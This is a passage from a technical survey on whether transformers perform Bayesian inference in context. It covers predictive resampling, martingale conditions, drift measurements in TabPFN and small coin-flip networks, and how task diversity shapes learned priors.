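Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers to output samples from the posterior over parameters instead of predicting outcomes. The samples were similar in quality to those from MCMC. This approach requires deciding in advance what the parameters are. Predictive resampling can start from a network that only predicts outcomes, and it lets the analyst choose the quantity of interest later.

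Prior-data fitted networks meet the conditions of the training argument about as well as any real system can, because their designers choose the prior and can generate as much data as their compute allows. The main risk is that a real dataset is unlike anything the prior would produce.

### Documents with a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that ordinary text has a structure similar to text generated by first drawing a task from a prior, even though nobody writes web pages that way. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such a document well, a model must work out from the first sentences what kind of document it is. In-context learning could use the same ability. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and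 "Marie Curie was", the model infers the shared pattern and gives "Polish" the highest probability.

In the mathematical model, each document has a hidden concept $\theta$, drawn from a prior. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a *hidden Markov model*, a chain of unobserved states in which each state depends only on the one before and emits one token. The ideal language model averages its predictions over the posterior for the concept. After $n$ examples, the weight of an incorrect concept $\theta$ relative to the correct concept $\theta^*$ is proportional to $e^{n\,r_n(\theta)}$, where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log likelihood ratio per example. If $r_n(\theta)$ converges to a negative number, this relative weight shrinks exponentially with $n$.

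The difficulty is that prompts do not look like training documents. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps may make a wrong concept look better than the right one. Xie and colleagues prove that the prompt still identifies the correct concept if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}\qquad\text{for every }\theta\neq\theta^*.$$

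The left side is the evidence that the $k$ tokens of one example provide against the rival, and the right side bounds the damage from the unnatural boundaries between examples. If each example favours the correct concept by a factor of 3 and each boundary reduces the odds by a factor of at most 2, the odds improve by a factor of at least 1.5 per example, and by a factor of more than 3,000 after 20 examples. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding boundaries. When some rivals are too similar to rule out, the excess error still falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

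This result is weaker than what predictive resampling requires. It shows that the model's top-ranked answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples goes to infinity, but uncertainty estimates depend on the probabilities themselves after a limited number of examples. The ideal predictor in this theory also need not treat the examples as exchangeable, because the hidden state carries over from one example to the next.

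The assumptions are also far from real text. The language model must fit the training distribution exactly, and the prompt's concept must be among those in the training data. Under that concept, every hidden state must be able to follow every other. All examples must have the same length, and each answer must be a single token. Real documents mix topics and contain long arguments and nested structures that a small set of hidden states cannot capture.

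To test whether the theory holds when training is only approximate, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept or random transitions, and when prompts came from concepts outside the training data. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and GPT-3 is also sensitive to example order.

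Chatbots also depart from the theory because developers continue to train them after the initial training on text. Fan analyses a common method, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Ideally, this method multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to one. If the original model gives heads a probability of 0.6, and heads earns one unit more reward than tails, then with $\beta=1$ the probability rises to 0.80. Even if the original model was a good Bayesian predictor of text, the new probability also reflects what the developers rewarded.

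### When the model's own predictions are exchangeable

Ye and Namkoong rely on de Finetti's theorem rather than on assumptions about how text arises. The theorem implies that a model is already Bayesian if its predictions for a series of documents are exchangeable, an observation they call "tautological."

The argument leaves open whether the prior is any good. A model that predicts heads with probability 0.5 forever is exchangeable, and its prior puts all its weight on a fair coin. Training is supposed to rule out such models. Statisticians sometimes tune a prior to give observed data a higher probability, a practice called empirical Bayes, and Ye and Namkoong point out that log-loss training does the same with a far more flexible model. They relate the loss to the quality of the resulting inferences through a bound of the form

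$$|\hat\tau-\tau^*|\;\lesssim\;\|g\|_\infty\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_\infty\,\|\,\hat p_\infty)}.$$

Here $p_\infty$ is the true predictive distribution after infinite data, $\hat p_\infty$ is the model's, and $\tau^*$ and $\hat\tau$ are the respective averages of a quantity $g$ under them. As the loss on infinite sequences approaches its minimum, the divergence goes to zero. For a coin, if the divergence is 0.005, the two frequencies of heads differ by at most 0.05. The result assumes that the data and the model both satisfy the martingale property exactly, and nobody can measure loss on infinite sequences.

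Ye and Namkoong also consider data from a source that the model's likelihood cannot represent. After $T$ observations, the loss per observation exceeds that of the closest distribution the model can represent by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $(\log T)/T$. This requires only that the implied prior give some weight to that closest distribution, which may help explain why in-context learning can work on data unlike the training data.

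Ordinary transformers are not exchangeable, because they receive information about the position of each token. Ye and Namkoong tried several remedies on regression problems with a known posterior:

- **Data augmentation** shuffles the examples during training.
- **Regularisation** adds a penalty whenever the prediction for the next observation differs from the prediction for the one after it. Under the martingale property the two agree.
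- **Masking** removes the position information, joins each input to its answer in a single token, and restricts which tokens can influence which.

Masking worked best. The masked network's rollouts were orders of magnitude closer to the exact posterior than those of the standard GPT-2 design, even though it had only 0.2 million parameters compared with 9 million. Longer training sequences still helped. With eight regression coefficients, the divergence from the exact posterior fell from 6.2 after training on sequences of 8 observations to 0.19 after training on sequences of 128.

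*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with Namkoong among its authors, corrects part of this picture. It shows that masking makes each prediction independent of the order of the prompt but does not make the generated sequence exchangeable. In the paper's example, a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 on each of the first two tosses. On the third toss, the probability of tails equals the share of heads so far. This rule does not depend on the order of the earlier tosses, but it badly violates the martingale property, which requires the forecasts for the second and third tosses to be equal after the first. After a first head, the forecast for tails is 1/3 on the second toss and 5/6 on the third, averaged over the second.

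Mittal and colleagues also compared masking that enforces order invariance with the standard causal mask, which lets each example draw only on earlier ones. Both performed about equally well on sequences of the training length, but the causal mask did about 10% better on longer ones. It also needed less computation for rollouts. Order invariance is easy to build into a network, but it seems to do little for the property that rollouts depend on.

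The same paper gives evidence that rollouts from well-trained networks are useful. In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. In a standard strategy, the agent draws a plausible average for each option from the posterior and picks the option with the highest draw. Mittal and colleagues compared draws based on long rollouts with draws of a single next reward. Long rollouts reduced the losses from poor choices by up to 60%. A single reward includes aleatoric noise that never shrinks, so an agent that relies on it can keep choosing the worse option however much data it has.

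### What transformers can compute and learn

The training argument identifies the ideal predictor without showing that a transformer can compute it. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, give an explicit construction for Gaussian processes. The predictive mean at a new input $x$ is

$$\mu(x)=k_x^\top(G+\sigma^2I)^{-1}Y,$$

where $Y$ holds the observed outcomes, $G$ the similarities between the observed inputs, $k_x$ their similarities to $x$, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Computing it means solving a system of linear equations. Attention, the operation with which a transformer combines information from different parts of its prompt, can carry out one step of an iterative solver. Each layer brings the answer closer, so the error falls exponentially with the number of layers. The variance needs the same kind of calculation,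 and a small final network turns the mean and variance into a bar chart of probabilities.

The construction also gives a reason why networks can fail on long prompts. The solver is sure to converge only if its step size stays below a limit. That limit shrinks as the largest eigenvalue of $G$ grows, and this eigenvalue tends to grow as observations are added. A step size that works for 50 observations may therefore fail for 500. Dividing the attention scores by their total corrects for this. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, networks without this normalisation failed on prompt lengths outside the training range, while those with it remained stable. Rollouts are prone to this problem because every generated observation makes the prompt longer.

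The existence of suitable weights does not mean that training will find them. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study how much data this takes. They split the expected squared error into a *Bayes gap*, the distance between the network and the ideal predictor, and a *posterior variance*, the error that even the ideal predictor makes because the prompt is short. For a network with $w$ learned features, trained on $N$ prompts of $p$ examples each, the Bayes gap is at most of the order

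$$w^{-2s/d}+\frac{w}{pN}+\frac1N,$$

where $d$ is the dimension of an example and $s$ measures how smooth the ideal predictor is. A larger network can represent the ideal predictor better but needs more data to fit. Longer prompts help only up to a point, because the last term depends on the number of prompts alone, and each prompt is one task. If the inputs at test time differ from those in training, the bound on the Bayes gap grows in proportion to the difference.

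This theorem covers a simplified transformer that gives all examples equal weight, and it assumes that the optimiser finds the best parameters. It also concerns only the predicted mean. The posterior variance in the formula is exactly the epistemic uncertainty that predictive resampling is meant to measure, but a network can achieve a small Bayes gap without providing any estimate of this variance.

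Measurements show how close training can bring a transformer to exact Bayesian prediction. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases. On coins of the first type, the first transformer's total log loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For exact Bayesian predictors with the corresponding priors, the difference was 2.290 bits.

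Harder problems needed larger networks. In one problem, each token encoded a pair of independent symbols, and the code changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer networks with more training lost about 0.040 bits per token more than a predictor that knew the source, close to the ideal 0.038. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports the same tendency in regression, where the ideal was harder to approximate with more dimensions and more components in the prior.

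Feder and Urbanke also tested a transformer on data outside its training family, which they made by scrambling the labels of a source with a fixed code. The extra loss was 2.309 bits per token for the transformer and 2.299 for the exact Bayesian predictor. The transformer had matched the Bayesian predictor closely enough to do about as badly on data that the prior excludes.

### From good forecasts to good rollouts

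A network can have low average loss and still produce misleading rollouts. For example, a network might give ideal predictions for the first 98 tosses of a coin, with a flat prior, and then stop updating. Its extra loss on real tosses never exceeds about 0.005 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per toss, which is less than 1% of the total loss for a nearly fair coin. But rollouts from a fixed forecast all settle on the same frequency of heads, so the martingale posterior has zero width, while the exact posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the training records ended at toss 98, stopping there would not have increased the network's training loss.

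This can happen because the divergence between whole sequences is the sum of the one-step divergences, as in the log-loss derivation, so a small average can add up to a large total. If the average is 0.001 nats per toss, the total over 100 generated tosses is 0.1 nats, and the probability of any event differs by at most 0.22 between the network's rollouts and the ideal ones. Over 5,000 tosses, the total is 5 nats, and the same bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the difference.

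Each term in that sum also averages over prompts drawn from $P$. During training, the network predicts each observation from a correct history, regardless of its own earlier predictions. In a rollout, the history contains the network's own output. If the network generates slightly too many heads, the surplus becomes evidence about the coin for later forecasts, which can raise the probability of heads further. The prompt may eventually become unlike most of the training data, where the network's forecasts are poor. *ROTE* (2026) gives the simplest version of the problem, in which each sequence has one correct continuation. A network with a 1% chance of error at each step, given a correct history, reproduces 100 steps without error 37% of the time.

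Whether errors must grow with length depends on whether the network can represent the true distribution. If some setting of the weights matches that distribution exactly, an earlier result shows that enough training data brings whole generated sequences close to the truth, with a guarantee that does not worsen with their length. If no setting does, log-loss training can choose a model whose error grows with sequence length, even when a much better model is available. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) build on the earlier result in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and prove that no training objective that adds up losses token by token can avoid this growth in error in general.

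Even the favourable result covers only sequences as long as those in training. Ye and Namkoong acknowledge that, without further constraints, predictions beyond that length are not guaranteed to be good. Experiments by Xie and colleagues show that average loss may reveal little about behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. In one comparison, an LSTM, an older type of network, had a slightly higher loss than a 16-layer transformer on held-out text similar to the training data (1.35 against 1.33), but its in-context accuracy was 96%, against 85% for the transformer.

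Log loss penalises violations of the martingale property only to the extent that they worsen predictions on real data. Ye and Namkoong's regulariser penalises them directly, but standard language-model pretraining has no such term. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the property.

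## When the procedure is valid and how it breaks

Predictive resampling can work despite some violations of the martingale property. The forecast in each rollout must converge, and the limits must have the right distribution across rollouts. Statisticians have found progressively weaker conditions under which the limits exist, but even the strictest of these conditions does not ensure that the limits have the right distribution.

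### Five conditions, from strict to weak

Let $p_i$ be the forecast for heads after $i$ flips, real or generated. The *drift* $b_i$ is the average change in the forecast when the model adds one flip of its own:

$$b_i=\mathbb{E}[p_i\mid y_{1:i-1}]-p_{i-1}=p_{i-1}\,p_i^{\text{H}}+(1-p_{i-1})\,p_i^{\text{T}}-p_{i-1},$$

where $p_i^{\text{H}}$ and $p_i^{\text{T}}$ are the forecasts after one more head and one more tail. If a model forecasts 0.60 now, and would forecast 0.65 after a head and 0.55 after a tail, the drift is $0.39+0.22-0.60=0.01$. For other kinds of data, the same definition applies to the forecast probability of any event.

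The strictest condition is *exchangeability*:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_N)=P(y_{\sigma(1)},\dots,y_{\sigma(N)})\quad\text{for every length }N\text{ and every reordering }\sigma.$$

The theorems of de Finetti and Doob then imply that the limits of the rollouts follow the exact posterior of some Bayesian model, though that model's prior may not be sensible.

The *martingale property* requires only that $b_i=0$ at every step, which is enough for the convergence and the unchanged centre described earlier. As a rollout continues, its flips also behave increasingly like an exchangeable sequence, a property called *asymptotic exchangeability*. However, the resulting posterior may only approximately match an ordinary Bayesian one when data are limited, and reordering the real flips can change it.

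*Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* introduces a weaker condition, *almost c.i.d.*, under which the forecast for the observation after next may differ slightly from the forecast for the next one:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P(y_{i+2}\mid y_{1:i}),\,P(y_{i+1}\mid y_{1:i})\big)\le\xi_i\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\xi_i\Big]<\infty.$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The sum of these distances must be finite. This condition allows some common prediction rules that are not martingales, such as kernel estimates, which place a smooth bump of probability on each observation. Kernel estimates draw each new value from an already smooth curve and then smooth it again, so the forecast spreads out a little on average. The paper proves that under this condition the forecasts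 converge and the data are asymptotically exchangeable. The proof does not establish properties of the limit, such as whether it has a density.

A *quasi-martingale* satisfies

$$\sum_i\mathbb{E}|b_i|<\infty$$

for each event separately, whereas almost c.i.d. puts a single bound on all events. For a coin the two conditions coincide, because the drifts for heads and tails are equal and opposite. Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN*, prove that forecasts converge under this condition when outcomes depend on inputs, as they do in tables. The outcomes must lie in a bounded range, and the forecasts must vary smoothly with the inputs. If the average size of the drift shrinks in proportion to $i^{-\beta}$, the sum is finite only when $\beta$ is greater than 1.

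Later work by Fortini and colleagues adds up the drifts with their signs, so that opposite errors can cancel. The basic *signed condition* is

$$\sum_{k\ge n}b_k\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty,\text{ with probability one.}$$

For example, the sizes of the drifts $+\tfrac1{100}, -\tfrac1{101}, +\tfrac1{102}, \ldots$ add up to infinity, but their signed sum converges. Forecasts also converge under this condition.

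With the three weaker conditions, the posterior may no longer be centred on the starting forecast. The changes along a rollout add up, so the centre moves by the total average drift:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{n+m}\mid y_{1:n}]-p_n=\sum_{k=n+1}^{n+m}\mathbb{E}[b_k\mid y_{1:n}].$$

A drift that averages $1/k^2$ at step $k$ is small enough for a quasi-martingale, but the drift remaining after ten real flips adds up to 0.095. With 6 heads in those ten flips and a flat prior, this would shift the posterior's centre from 0.58 to about 0.68.

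### Measuring drift in trained networks

TabPFN appears to violate the martingale property, though the evidence is indirect. Fortini and colleagues cite a simulation from *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* that suggests this, but they note that its set-up is not fully specified.

*TabMGP* reports a test of the almost c.i.d. condition. The test started from 100 rows with two inputs and a yes-or-no outcome, held the inputs of all future rows at one fixed value, and measured the drift at every twentieth row up to row 1,100. The researchers repeated it for ten input values. The running total of the absolute drift should have levelled off if the condition held, but it kept growing. This suggests a violation but doesn't prove one, because beyond about 1,000 rows any real drift was smaller than the network's numerical precision, and rounding errors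 would keep adding to the total even if the true drift were zero.

Fortini and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with the quasi-martingale condition. They gave TabPFN 25 rows from a logistic regression. Because the input could take only four values, they could calculate the drift after each prompt exactly by trying every possible next row. They averaged the size of the drift over 100 rollouts of 1,000 generated rows. The fitted exponent $\beta$ was 0.87 when TabPFN averaged its forecasts over 8 shuffled versions of the table, and 0.73 when it averaged over 16. Both are below the required value of 1, but late in the rollouts the drift again approached the limits of precision, which tends to flatten the fitted curve. Noise may not be the whole explanation, because the larger ensemble's forecasts should be less noisy, yet its exponent was no closer to 1.

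The quantities of interest were more stable than these tests might suggest. *TabMGP* tracked how far regression coefficients moved from their starting values in 30 set-ups. The average distance levelled off within 500 generated rows in most set-ups, and by 1,000 in the slower ones. This is good evidence that the rollouts settle, but it doesn't show that they settle on the right values.

Coin flips allow a cleaner test, because there are no inputs to simulate and three forecasts are enough to compute the drift exactly. Fortini and colleagues trained two small transformers, without position information, on sequences of 1,024 flips with biases drawn from a flat prior. They trained one for 600 steps and the other for 50,000. Each then generated 16 rollouts of 10,001 flips, almost ten times the training length.

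The drift was only a few millionths per flip. Its fitted exponent was 1.155 for the 600-step network and 1.108 for the 50,000-step network, so both passed the quasi-martingale test. In a check on eight versions of the exact Bayesian predictor with known errors added, the method recovered the correct exponents to within about 0.03. The signed sums of the remaining drift also shrank on every rollout. Both networks failed a stricter quasi-martingale test, which multiplies each term by $\sqrt i$ and needs an exponent above 1.5. Passing the stricter test is one way to justify replacing the rollouts with a normal approximation, but using the rollouts themselves does not require it.

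The two networks differed greatly in quality, which these results don't show. At flip 2,000, the squared sum of the remaining drift was about 0.64 times the variance of the remaining movement for the 600-step network and 0.005 times for the 50,000-step network, which correspond to remaining biases of about 0.8 and 0.07 standard deviations. The 600-step network's rollouts also converged too soon, and when the share of heads ended near 0 or 1, their variance was only 0.3 to 0.5 times the correct value.

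### The right forecast with the wrong spread

As the earlier comparison of updating weights showed, a model can have no drift at all and still give the wrong spread. As an illustration, take the coin with 6 heads in 10 flips and a flat prior, and represent it by an urn with 7 balls for heads and 5 for tails. To generate a flip, draw a ball, return it and add $r$ balls of the same colour, where $r$ may be a fraction. Ordinary Bayesian updating has $r=1$. For any $r$, the average forecast after one generated flip is

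$$\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{7+r}{12+r}+\frac{5}{12}\cdot\frac{7}{12+r}=\frac{7(12+r)}{12(12+r)}=\frac{7}{12}.$$

The same calculation works from any later state of the urn, so the martingale property holds exactly. The generated flips are also exchangeable. Dividing the ball counts by $r$ gives an ordinary urn that starts with $7/r$ and $5/r$ balls and adds one ball at a time, so the limiting share of heads has a $\text{Beta}(7/r,5/r)$ distribution.

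| Balls added per flip, $r$ | Forecast for next flip | Posterior for the bias | Standard deviation | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 7/12 | Beta(28, 20) | 0.070 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 7/12 | Beta(7, 5) | 0.137 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 7/12 | Beta(1.75, 1.25) | 0.247 | 0.63 |

The urn with $r=1/4$ gives the same predictions as a Bayesian who started with a Beta(22, 16) prior and saw the same ten flips. That prior carries as much weight as 38 earlier flips, so although it is coherent, it is wrong for someone who knew nothing about the coin.

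A test of drift can't tell these urns apart, because all three have zero drift. A test of how far the forecast moves late in a rollout can't either, since after 2,000 generated flips one more flip moves the forecast by almost the same amount in all three. The first few updates distinguish them best. After one more head, the forecast rises to 0.592 with $r=1/4$, to 0.615 with $r=1$ and to 0.688 with $r=4$. A language model processes real and generated flips in the same way, so researchers can measure this response on real sequences. However, training only weakly corrects errors in this response. If $r=1$ is correct, a model with $r=1/4$ has a posterior only half as wide as it should be, but its expected loss on the flip after that head is only about 0.001 nats higher, out of a total of about 0.67.

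*Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* takes only the first forecast from the network, then switches to an updating rule that is a martingale by design. The rule gives the $i$-th observation a weight proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a setting of the rule, not a measure of drift. Every value above 1/2 gives a convergent martingale, but the width of the posterior shrinks in proportion to $n^{1/2-\beta}$, so the choice of $\beta$ largely determines the reported uncertainty. In one test, setting $\beta=1$ made the intervals far too narrow. The paper uses smaller values for tables with more inputs, which slows convergence. With 200 real rows, ten inputs and 1,000 generated rows, the spread reaches only 62% of its final value, and the paper corrects for this by enlarging the weights. Fortini and colleagues object that the result describes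 a hybrid of the network and the added rule, not the network itself.

### What can go wrong in a language model

The most obvious problem is that two orderings of the same real data can give posteriors with different centres. Averaging over many orderings, which *TabMGP* mentions as a remedy, reduces this effect but takes more computation.

Position effects can also distort the spread of the forecasts without shifting their mean. A model that always gives the latest flip a weight of 5%, so that $p_{i+1}=0.95\,p_i+0.05\,y_{i+1}$, has zero drift. But because the weight never shrinks, the forecast can't settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and every rollout eventually produces only heads or only tails. If the forecast starts at 7/12, its standard deviation across rollouts passes the correct 0.137 after about 32 flips and approaches 0.493. Removing position information would rule out this kind of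 recency effect but not all drift, as the coin-trained transformers show.

Errors can also accumulate over a rollout. If a model slips with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, independently of earlier slips, the chance of at least one slip in $m$ steps is $1-(1-\epsilon)^m$. At the 1% error rate used earlier, this is almost 100% for 5,000 steps. But this probability doesn't measure how much the slips change the result. In the urn with $r=1$, suppose each slip produces a head regardless of the balls. The average share of heads then rises from 0.583 to 0.592 after 100 flips and to 0.608 after 5,000. Both increases are small compared with the posterior's standard deviation of 0.137. Later slips matter less because each adds one ball to an urn that already holds more balls.

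But if these rollouts continued forever, they would all end with a share of heads equal to 1, so their distribution would have the wrong centre and no spread. The model is still a quasi-martingale, because the drift is always upwards and its total cannot exceed the distance from the starting forecast to 1. If the slips were heads or tails with equal probability, the rollouts would all converge to one half. Lengthening a rollout therefore reduces the error from stopping early but gives systematic errors more time to build up. Better training seems to help, since the 50,000-step coin network accumulated much less drift.

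Long rollouts can also exceed the sequence length the model was trained on. Suppose it was trained on sequences of 1,024 flips and, like the network in the earlier example, stops updating its forecast near the end of that length. With 10 real flips, 1,014 generated ones fit, and the final forecasts capture about 99% of the posterior variance. With 1,000 real flips, only 24 fit, and the forecasts capture about 2%. If the forecasts become erratic instead of freezing, the centre of the estimated posterior can also shift.

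The coin-trained transformers handled rollouts almost ten times their training length, but they had no position information. In such long rollouts, a language model that uses positions would have to process positions that were absent from its training data. TabPFN is limited to 10,000 rows, including both real and generated data. *TabMGP* uses a regression example to show that its posterior narrows as real data accumulate, because a classification example would have needed too many rows.

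Sampling temperature is easier to control. Many programs raise each predicted probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescale before drawing. The draws come from the model's own predictive distribution only when $T=1$. TabPFN's default is 0.9, which would change a forecast of 0.583 to 0.592. Both *TabMGP* and Fortini and colleagues reset the temperature to 1.

The effect grows over a rollout because each draw changes the next forecast. In the urn with $r=1$, any temperature between 0 and 1 favours the more common colour, so one colour eventually takes over in every rollout. The spread becomes too wide, and the centre moves further from one half. Temperatures above 1 pull every rollout towards one half until no spread remains. At $T=0$, the program always picks the most probable outcome, so every rollout is the same unbroken run of heads. These are limits, and a short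 rollout at 0.9 would show a much weaker effect. In a related test, *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* scaled the width of the network's first predictive distribution. The resulting intervals contained the true value less often with a factor of 0.8 and more often with a factor of 1.25.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can also alter the probabilities. Its effect on any particular forecast is hard to determine, whereas the developer usually knows the temperature. If the effect in Fan's idealised analysis recurs at every step of a rollout, the changes compound. With the same reward that turned 0.6 into 0.80 in the earlier example, the share of heads in the urn would rise from 0.58 to about 0.88 after 100 flips, ignoring random variation. The centre moves first, and the spread shrinks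 as the rollouts approach 1. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and real rewards will rarely favour heads over tails. If the reward favours confident answers in general, the effect is more like that of a low temperature. *TabMGP* uses a version of TabPFN trained only on synthetic exchangeable data, not the later versions that were trained further on real datasets.

Finally, the data may not be exchangeable. Suppose every day is either sunny or rainy, and tomorrow's weather is the same as today's with probability 0.9. On a sunny day, a perfect model gives sun a probability of 0.9 for tomorrow and 0.82 for the day after. Its drift is $-0.08$, and its forecasts jump between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. The model fails all five conditions even though its forecasts are correct. Across rollouts, its final forecasts would have a standard deviation of 0.4, but the long-run share of sunny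 days is one half. The share of sunny days in each rollout converges to the right value, so here the analyst should use the generated data and not the final forecast.

The opposite mistake is to treat dependent data as exchangeable. With weather this persistent, a long record gives about as much information on the share of sunny days as a record of independent days one-ninth as long. A model that ignores the dependence would give a posterior about three times too narrow.

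Tables raise a further problem if earlier outcomes influence later inputs. Fortini and colleagues prove that future outcomes eventually behave like independent draws given their inputs, assuming that once the past inputs are known, past outcomes carry no extra information about the next input. A clinical trial that assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better breaks this assumption, because the next patient's treatment depends on how earlier patients fared.

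## Small transformers whose true posterior is known

The conditions for valid rollouts are hard to verify, but with a small transformer trained on simulated data, researchers can compare the rollouts with the true posterior. Aswadi and colleagues did this in July 2026 for networks trained on urns, linear regression and Markov chains, to find out what prior and posterior a trained network has learned, which may differ from those in its training data. Ye and Namkoong had already compared rollouts from small transformers with exact posteriors. Aswadi and colleagues also recover priors and test prompts from tasks outside the training data.

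### A prior from an empty prompt

A rollout that starts from real data produces a draw from the network's implicit posterior. The same procedure produces a draw from its implicit prior if the rollout starts with no data, only a special start token for the network to condition on.

Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with coin flips. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 511 flips, with biases drawn from a flat prior, and generated 1,000 rollouts of 450 flips each. From an empty prompt, the frequencies of heads were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as the flat prior requires. They also used a prompt with 5 heads and 27 tails, for which the exact posterior is Beta(6, 28), with a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.064. The frequencies in the rollouts closely matched this posterior too. Stopping after 450 flips should make the spread only about 3% too small, by the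 formulas given earlier.

The two comparisons test different things, because a network could have the right prior and still update it wrongly, for example by giving the latest flips too much weight. Agreement on both is good evidence that this network updates approximately by Bayes' rule.

### Why comparing predictions is not enough

Earlier studies of such networks compared their predictions with those of an ideal Bayesian. Aswadi and colleagues show how this can mislead, using a regression with two coefficients and one observation, with inputs (1, 1) and outcome 1. This is evidence that the coefficients add up to about 1. With a normal prior, the posterior has a single peak, centred on (0.5, 0.5). A "spike-and-slab" prior, which gives each coefficient a good chance of being zero, favours explanations in which one coefficient accounts for nearly all of the sum. Its posterior has the same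 mean but a very different shape.

For a new input of (1, −1), both posteriors give an average prediction of 0, so comparing average predictions would not distinguish them. Comparing whole predictive distributions would, because the distribution has one peak under the normal prior and two under the other. But in the urn and Markov chain problems, the forecast for the next observation depends only on the posterior mean, so even whole predictive distributions can't distinguish posteriors with the same mean. Predictive resampling can recover more about the posterior from the same forecasts because it draws an observation from each forecast and adds it to the data before making the next forecast.

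Mittal and colleagues call using a single forecast *one-step inference* and using a whole rollout *multi-step inference*. They compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same, unknown side. Both coins have a forecast of 1/2 for heads, so one-step inference gives no reason to prefer either. But someone who wants as many heads as possible in ten tosses should toss the second coin first and switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. This strategy gives 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 from the fair coin alone.

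The paper also calculates how much information one-step inference loses. Suppose we predict $k$ future observations by treating them as independent draws from the current forecast. For normal data, the expected log likelihood is then lower than that of the correct joint prediction by

$$\tfrac12\big[k\log(1+\rho)-\log(1+k\rho)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the epistemic variance divided by the noise variance. For 100 observations the loss is about 32 nats if $\rho=1$, but only 0.15 nats if $\rho=0.01$. One-step inference is therefore nearly harmless once there is plenty of data, and worst when there is little.

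In the bandit problems described earlier, however, the damage can last. With proper posterior draws, the agent's total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Mittal and colleagues prove that the loss can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the agent draws only a single next reward. Suppose one option pays 1 on average, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and the alternative always pays 0. Even an agent that knows the average exactly would choose the wrong option 16% of the time, because the reward it draws would be below 0.

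They also tested *active learning*, in which a system chooses which data points to have labelled. The inputs fell into 100 clusters, some much noisier than others. A transformer that chose points by the variation between rollouts needed nearly ten times fewer labels to reach the same accuracy as one that used single forecasts. Single forecasts don't distinguish noisy clusters from unfamiliar ones. The test was favourable because the transformer had trained on data from the same source.

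### Memorising and generalising priors

Which prior a network should learn isn't obvious when its training data contain a limited number of tasks. Suppose every training coin has a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and the prompt has 11 heads and 9 tails. A *memorising* prior allows only the two training biases, and its posterior gives 0.8 a probability of 16/17. A *generalising* prior covers the wider population the tasks came from. If that population is uniform, the posterior is Beta(12, 10), centred near 0.55. Log loss favours the memorising prior because the training data contain no other coins.

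Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that transformers do not always learn it. In their main experiments, each task was a vector of eight regression coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. Each network trained on new data from a fixed set of $J$ tasks, $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(J)}$. The memorising posterior gives each of these tasks a weight according to how well it fits the prompt,

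$$P\big(w^{(j)}\mid\text{prompt}\big)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(y_i-x_i^\top w^{(j)}\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The generalising posterior is a normal distribution with mean $(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^\top Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ hold the inputs and outcomes in the prompt. This mean is the estimate from *ridge regression*, a version of least squares that shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

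Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks predicted like the memorising posterior and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a *task-diversity threshold* by training on more data from the same tasks. Extra data moved predictions towards memorising below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. For their main network, the threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. The "non-Bayesian" in the title means only that the network does not use the training tasks as its prior. Its predictions still match those of a Bayesian with the wider prior.

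The threshold depends on the network as well as the problem. It was lower for a smaller network and for one with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The threshold grew only roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

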